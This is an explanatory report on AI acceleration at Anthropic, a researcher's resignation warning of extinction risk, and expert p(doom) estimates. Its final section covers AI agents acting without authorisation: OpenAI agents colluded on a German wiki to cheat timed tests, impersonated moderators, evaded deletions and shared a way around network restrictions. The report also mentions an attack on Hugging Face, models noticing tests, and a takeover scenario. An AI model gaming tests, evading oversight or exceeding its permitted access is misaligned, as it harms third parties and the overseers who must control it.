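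The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the former pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave different results, which the formula above converts into months.

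| METR's analysis | Speed relative to before | Months for a former year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternatives | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Highest of the alternatives | 2.9 | 4.1 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

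METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this is uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can examine the benchmark estimate, but have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the rest, including the role of AI.

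Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much help from AI it would take to double a year's progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of a year's progress. To double the total while the contribution from computing stays the same, better methods must contribute three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the output takes nine times as much work.

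Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff informally report. The same reasoning can also count against METR's conclusion, because anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers now do ten days' work in one has reason to doubt that AI explains most of the doubling.

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Either observing or expecting such progress meets the threshold. In an August report, the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not reached a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, it called a factor above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly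 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold by then. Given the range of estimates, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, and a company using such a precise threshold has wide discretion over when to announce crossing it.

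Anthropic announced it on 10 November in an amended filing for its share sale. The company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones.

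## 8 to 10 September: Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Pachocki had argued for slower research while staying at OpenAI. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and made a much blunter case in seven posts on X. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of text. He had spent three years on this at OpenAI and Anthropic and was now leaving the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

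Coxon spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on an interview with him. TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, which would make his stay little more than two months. Either way, he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which takes six months. He still held shares in OpenAI.

### The seven posts

Coxon began by writing that neither employer was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Queally (2026) reproduced the whole series in Common Dreams.

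In the second post he warned readers not to underestimate the technology. He said AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and acquire real power and resources. He added that everyone had seen progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing.

In his third post, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

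He then explained why such people keep building, with a different reason for each company. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes, in his view, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. His answer about OpenAI narrows the claim in the third post, because if many people there have not taken in the stakes, those who fear extinction are a smaller group than "the people building AI".

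The fifth post was about who has the right to decide. Coxon called accepting the race and entering its final stage a "hubristic gamble" and said nobody should launch it from a private company's Slack. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

Coxon was nevertheless optimistic about coordination, writing in the sixth post that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might require costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

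In the last post, he asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start reinforcement learning on a superintelligent model without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

One reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the warning left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That is fair for ordinary readers, since Coxon's requests were for labs, researchers and, by implication, governments. He was clearer about governments in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, where he said that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown by the industry. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) report in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* that people who share his view want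 something like an arms control treaty, especially between the United States and China, because no company or country will slow down unless the others do.

The posts also leave out how AI might kill everyone. Huo described the usual scenario on American public radio the next day: AI improves itself too fast for safety work to keep up, people lose the ability to shape its goals, and agents secretly take control of resources and then remove humanity as an obstacle. Huo added that "we're not there yet".

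### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

Coxon's first-hand evidence is mostly about people. He had heard colleagues express fear in private. He told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on. He had also worked with models that recognised when they were being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Apollo's tests of Astra, published a few days earlier, support that last claim.

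Coxon had told the Wall Street Journal that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, and he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So when he wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, he was objecting to its part in the race, not to any particular breach. Axios called him a whistleblower, but Gizmodo noted that he had himself acknowledged revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

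Coxon's other claims were predictions. He expected superhuman systems soon, and feared that once AI could improve itself, it might advance far enough to refuse commands. His view of the pace carries some weight because, as a pretraining researcher, he saw how quickly new models improved before the public did. He did not work on alignment, so he has less authority on whether people would lose control. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models.

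Critics said Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the dominant companies. Coxon replied that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. His OpenAI shares complicate that answer slightly, but a public accusation of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their price. The charge is more plausible against companies preparing to sell shares than against an employee who had just given some up.

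### Hubinger's reply

Coxon's posts became harder to dismiss when Evan Hubinger, who ran Anthropic's Alignment Science team, endorsed them. Hubinger's title was alignment science lead, though news reports gave him other ranks, including head of alignment and "serving executive".

Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, an estimate that critics have disputed. He thought Anthropic was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on course to solve the problem.

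In a second post, which Queally also quotes, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had stated in its latest risk report. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had thought.

Several accounts of this exchange made it sound more alarming than it was. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, whereas Hubinger had said "not clearly on track", which leaves room for success. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, so it does not estimate the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030. Even so, it was remarkable for the person in charge of this research to say publicly that the company had no plan for its hardest case.

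### Other staff and the two companies

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check), recommended Coxon's thread the same night. He said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

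Marks also wrote that developers have methods that nudge models towards better behaviour, but none that reliably aligns them. "Insofar as there is a plan", Marks wrote, it is to make models good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. Coxon seems to have meant something like this when he wrote of rushing alignment. The approach depends on the first models being trustworthy enough to train the next ones, which Marks had just said developers cannot yet guarantee.

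Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) identified Benton as another Anthropic safety researcher. The software blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that two OpenAI safety staff members, also writing in a personal capacity, said the labs should slow down.

These replies confirm that some well-placed people at Anthropic hold the beliefs Coxon described. They don't show how common those beliefs are across the industry, because people who agree with a viral post are more likely to answer it than people who think it overblown. An open letter from July is better evidence of wider concern. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Pachocki, Marks and Anthropic co-founders, to ask the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. But people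 could sign the letter without believing that extinction was likely, so it supports Coxon's call for a slowdown better than it supports the claim in the third post.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had an immediate comment for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and OpenAI later declined to comment to three outlets. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This did not address Coxon's criticism, which was not about the safeguards on Anthropic's current products.

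Amodei went further on 13 September, the day after publishing his own plan for pacing. According to paddo, he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger of self-improving AI and the significance of the Hugging Face attack, but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wanted progress to continue more slowly.

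### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's opening post had 86 million views by the morning of 9 September, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. The count passed 115 million later that day, was above 150 million on 10 September, and had reached 169 million by the morning of 13 September. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) presented the early view counts as more than 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times.

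Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a post that drew 6.1 million views, about a twenty-eighth of Coxon's total. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and drew roughly 1 million views in two days. Both were safety specialists, and Leike was far better known in the field than Coxon.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to the public mood. When Leike resigned, organised opposition to data centres barely existed. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. A public that already resented AI companies was readier to believe the worst of them. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and still reached few people. The polls also measured worries about power bills and local building projects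 rather than about human extinction.

Events since February probably mattered more. Huo, asked on the radio what had changed, cited the agents that had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. Leike and Sharma had no comparable example.

Coxon was also easier to understand. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" criticized one company's priorities, although Lichtenberg calls his post nearly identical to Coxon's. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Coxon told readers that the people making AI thought it might soon kill them. People in the field already knew this, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people learning for the first time that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

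According to paddo, the posts spread so widely because senior colleagues, who had stayed silent after earlier resignations, agreed in public this time. Hubinger and Marks replied early enough to help, but their replies cannot explain all of the reach, because the posts needed a large audience before many people would look for replies.

The launch also looks planned. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Sceptics took this as a sign of a campaign, but people who resign with a message often brief a newspaper first, and a briefing alone does not explain the 169 million views.

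Chance may also have enlarged Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. The cycle can begin with something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, though it helps explain why politicians of both American parties responded within about two days.

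### Whether to stay or leave

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. His reaction is understandable, because someone who thinks a technology has a one in ten chance of killing everyone would seem to have an overwhelming reason not to help build it, and good intentions do not obviously change that.

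Marks said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against others who would build AI less safely or abuse it. Marks stayed in the hope that safety research would make extinction less likely. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, describes people at every AI company who would rather be doing anything else, and who go to work because they think AI will kill us if they don't.

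This defence depends on comparing what happens if a person stays with what happens if they leave. If, for illustration, the risk of extinction is 10% with a good safety team at the leading company and 12% without one, the team does more good by staying, even though a 10% risk is frightening.

Coxon objects that the comparison takes the race for granted. If enough researchers refused to continue on the present terms, the companies might have to slow down, and the risk might fall to 5%. No single researcher can bring that about by resigning, but if they all stay because they expect the race to happen anyway, their work helps ensure that it does.

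The argument for staying also depends on the job. Hubinger and Marks study how to make models safe. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by staying he could have reduced the risk only indirectly, by keeping a careful company ahead of careless ones. His decision to leave can therefore be consistent with theirs to stay. The distinction is imperfect, because better safety methods can also let a company release a stronger model sooner.

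The weakest part of the defence is the belief that competitors are worse. Employees of every company can believe this, but they cannot all be right, and they have a financial interest in believing it. Coxon's remark about excessive paranoia is relevant because staff who overestimate how reckless their rivals are will also overestimate the good they do by racing them.

Coxon asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" but did not tell them to resign. They could make such a call without leaving, and Marks had already made one by signing the July letter.

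## What supports an extinction estimate above 10%, and what critics say

Hubinger's estimate, a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, is a personal degree of belief. Insurers can work out the risk of a house fire from how often houses have burned, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity to count. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a box of ten.

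Extinction estimates can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them. But if humanity is still here in 2036, the extinction estimate may still have been reasonable, and if it isn't, nobody will be left to evaluate the estimate.

People in the field call their own estimate p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them take doom to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Musk has said about 20%, Amodei 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who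 offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) only that "It's not zero". Hubinger is clearly not alone, but these people read one another's estimates, so their agreement around 10% is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

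A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, since (1 − 0.0105)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9. The yearly figure is slightly above 1% because each year's risk applies only if people have survived the years before. At that rate, the risk over the next four years would be about 4%. But Hubinger considers present models low-risk and worries about self-improving ones, so most of his 10% presumably falls in the later years.

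The news report *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed the meaning of Hubinger's estimate by describing it as the risk "without proper safeguards". His post doesn't include that condition, so his figure already accounts for whatever safety work he expects companies to do.

### The argument in four steps

Hubinger gave no calculation in his post, but the worries he and Coxon described together form an argument. It begins with the claim that AI will soon do most of the work of improving itself and become far more capable than people. The best evidence for this is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

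Forecasters outside the labs have been more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

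By the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The next step in the argument is that developers will not have learned how to ensure that such a system has the aims they intend. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for this yet, and Pachocki says no company has solved alignment. But unintended aims need not endanger everyone; the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to get a passing score.

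The usual reply is that almost any ambitious aim gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, so people could become an obstacle even if the system is not hostile to them. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions an extreme version, a thought experiment in which AI turns the Earth into paper clip factories. The July logs offer modest support for the idea. Most of the agents METR sampled joined the attack partly to gain shared infrastructure or credentials, though they needed these only for a test.

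A system with dangerous aims would also have to be able to overpower people. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents showed some of these abilities in July, but Hugging Face locked them out within days.

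Finally, extinction requires that nobody stops the system or its developers in time. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, objected to this step. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) reports that he called the alarm a "doom loop" and said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harm.

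The median expert in the LEAP round of May and June 2026 gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Such a restriction might help less than it appears to, because a company can run a dangerous model without releasing it, as OpenAI did in July.

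The estimated chance of extinction is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The values below are illustrative.

| Outlook | Self-improving AI within ten years | Its aims are not secure | It can kill everyone | Nobody stops it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Undecided | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.8% |
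| Sceptical | 30% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.06% |

The worried person's result is 200 times the sceptic's, although their estimates for any one step differ by at most a factor of ten. Reaching 10% requires an average probability of about 56% for each of the four steps, so Hubinger's figure requires more than a vague suspicion about each one.

This method can produce an estimate that is too low or too high. People tend to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened, which makes the total too low. For example, an AI that can redesign itself is also more likely to be able to outwit its developers. The table also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. The total may be too high if people accept a chain of four steps and overlook a fifth that would have stopped the disaster.

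### Whether AI could kill everyone

Many scientific critics focus on the claim that AI could kill all humans. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks but that he knew of no realistic scenario for human extinction, The Next Web reports. Marcus (2026) also argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon was in a position to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but that some of what he said in his posts was speculation outside his expertise.

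Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the possible routes to extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and that nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause it. Pandemics were a bigger threat. But Vermeer wrote in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many more than humanity would need to recover.

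Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and develops AI systems for protein design, doubts that anyone could make such a disease. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) reports Wilke's view that physics and biology limit what an AI-designed virus can do, so one that is both highly lethal and highly contagious is unlikely. A more intelligent designer would face the same limits. Belshaw would rather see public health services concentrate on outbreaks of existing diseases such as measles and COVID.

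Past biological attacks also killed far fewer people than predicted in the worst forecasts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people. Many more people have advanced biological training now than in 2001, but few want to use it as a weapon.

That history is only partly reassuring, because AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that only "a very small tweak" separates work on gene therapies from making a virus much more harmful. Jha has an interest in the subject, having since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. Axios also notes that experts hotly debate the size of the risk. Even if Jha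 is right, his point supports fears of a terrible epidemic much better than fears of extinction.

People who fear extinction have a better answer to Vermeer. An AI that had already taken control could combine several methods, rather than rely on one disease or one war, and spend years looking for survivors. It could also use a method that people can't think of today. That last point is hard to accept as evidence, however, because it could be used to answer any objection.

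The critics' arguments don't rule out disasters short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and says most people could die, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. A disaster that left only Vermeer's 800,000 survivors would still kill almost everyone, and it would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could never regain control from the machines.

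### What surveys and forecasters say

Surveys usually produce lower figures than Hubinger's. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10% when the question was specifically about this happening through loss of control of advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. The answers evidently depended on the wording of the question or on who answered it.

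The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants more time and an incentive to be accurate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The reading material may have influenced both groups, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

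By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups, however, underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to AI advances that then happened, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, an AI-written summary. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' very low extinction estimate, though someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about what it will do.

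In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. They were much closer on whether AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics put the chance of that at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. So much of their disagreement was about timing and how bad the effects would be.

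Newer surveys have asked about lesser catastrophes. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give anonymous ratings, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing was done. That resembles Hubinger's number but measures something quite different, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts any outcome with more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic.

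The LEAP round of May and June 2026 is the closest recent comparison. Forecasters estimated, for two scenarios, the chance of AI causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Study | Respondents | Event | Typical answer |
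|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machine learning researchers | Extinction or similarly severe outcome | 5%, or 10% when asked about loss of control |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Concerned people and sceptics | 22 people chosen for their opposing views | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
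| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar by 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |
| LEAP, slow progress, 2026 | AI experts | More than 10% of people die | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| LEAP, rapid progress, 2026 | AI experts | More than 10% of people die | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

Even in the rapid scenario, the LEAP experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050, a fifth of the yearly rate in Hubinger's estimate. The disaster they were estimating is also one that most of humanity could survive. But they answered before anyone outside the companies knew about the Hugging Face attack, so the institute's next figures may be higher.

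Combining the two scenarios into one overall risk requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute published a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030, but later had to correct its description of that figure. Discussion of the institute's announcement showed that panelists had been predicting how the panel would vote, rather than stating the probability of rapid progress.

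### Vague warnings, past predictions and present harms

Other critics objected to how the warnings were made. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and found none in Coxon's posts. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and warned that general fear would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, noted that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company's practices.

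The criticism of Coxon is fair, but OpenAI and METR had already published much of the detail about the July attack and the difficulty of monitoring new models. Nobody can provide direct evidence of a future extinction, but researchers could say which results would make them want to stop. Forlini also acknowledged that a warning with few details might encourage others to speak, because they would feel less pressure to prove everything themselves.

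Insiders have also often been wrong about the future. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have failed and that working in the industry makes people's predictions less reliable. This argument has some merit, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to choose a career in it, and companies may gain from making their products sound powerful. But outsiders have been wrong too, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

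In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. That is hard to reconcile with Hinton's actions and views, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks and told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate.

Some writers' main objection to the extinction debate is that it takes attention from harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war while executives grow very rich. The complaint has some force, because attention is limited and a treaty on superintelligence would do nothing for a town that doesn't want a data centre.

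The two concerns overlap more than this suggests. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Requiring companies to test their systems and report accidents could reduce those risks and give earlier warning of a loss of control.

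### Whether governments should use such numbers

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They said forecasters have no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so their figures are personal judgements expressed as numbers. In their view, a government that restricts companies or citizens owes them a better justification than a forecaster's intuition.

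But a government that does nothing is also judging that the risk is small enough to accept. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Much smaller risks could still matter. If the sceptics' 0.12% were the chance that all eight billion people alive today would die, the expected death toll would be almost ten million.

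That arithmetic, taken too far, would justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 deaths on average, and nobody can tell by intuition whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion. Governments can justify outside testing and accident reporting without settling on a figure, because these measures cost little and also help against lesser disasters. A temporary ban on improving AI, which Coxon raised as a possibility, would delay medical and scientific benefits, so the case for it depends much more on whose estimate is right.

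New evidence may not settle this disagreement soon. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for short-term developments that would bring its concerned and sceptical groups closer together. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart, and the institute expected one of the best developments it found to narrow that gap by only one point.

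## Further reports of agents entering other organisations' systems

While commentators argued about the risk of extinction, volunteers and journalists uncovered smaller failures that had already happened. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that their models had entered or misused other people's systems.

These cases differed in important ways, though headlines tended to group them together as AI "going rogue". Some agents used other people's websites to exchange messages that their developer had not allowed. Some attacked outsiders, for example by trying to steal access keys. And some companies ran hacking tests that they thought were cut off from the internet but had connected by mistake. In such tests, one incident can involve both a human error in making the connection and a separate problem with what the model then does with it.

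### The German programmers' wiki

On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the past decade. Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit. The group had spent late August searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026). It got some of its ideas by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for such message boards, according to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

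The agents were looking up facts on the web under time limits, usually with five questions per task. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for a later question, so an agent that knew the later questions in advance had a large advantage. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers and share results, and some tried to predict the next questions.

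OpenAI had meant these agents to read the internet but not write to it. They made their first successful post on DseWiki on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June, when they began to address one another directly. On 19 June an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. Other agents impersonated the moderators. On 20 June one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another said it had worked.

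Franzen reports that the agents created more than 3,700 identities, which averaged about five posts each. One agent could use several names, so this isn't a count of agents. About half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI. The names are weak evidence on their own, but OpenAI acknowledged the incident once it was public, without saying which model was involved.

The known harm was small. A volunteer had to clean up thousands of posts, and the agents tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed this. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents posted, so they do not know what the agents wrote in their private reasoning or whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

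The wiki case matters mainly because nobody had asked the agents to hack anything, yet they still broke a rule to get better results. The tight time limits did give them a strong reason to look for help. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so people could argue that the company had got the behaviour it asked for.

### At least a dozen other sites

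Other volunteers soon joined the search, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them finding one new site after another. Reuters counted at least 10 more, and on 9 September Nolan (2026) put the number at 12 or more in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Both counts depend on where people could look, because a site that keeps a public record of every edit is much easier to search than one without.

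Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher between May and July, leaving links to help one another. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. These messages were unauthorised, much like those on DseWiki.

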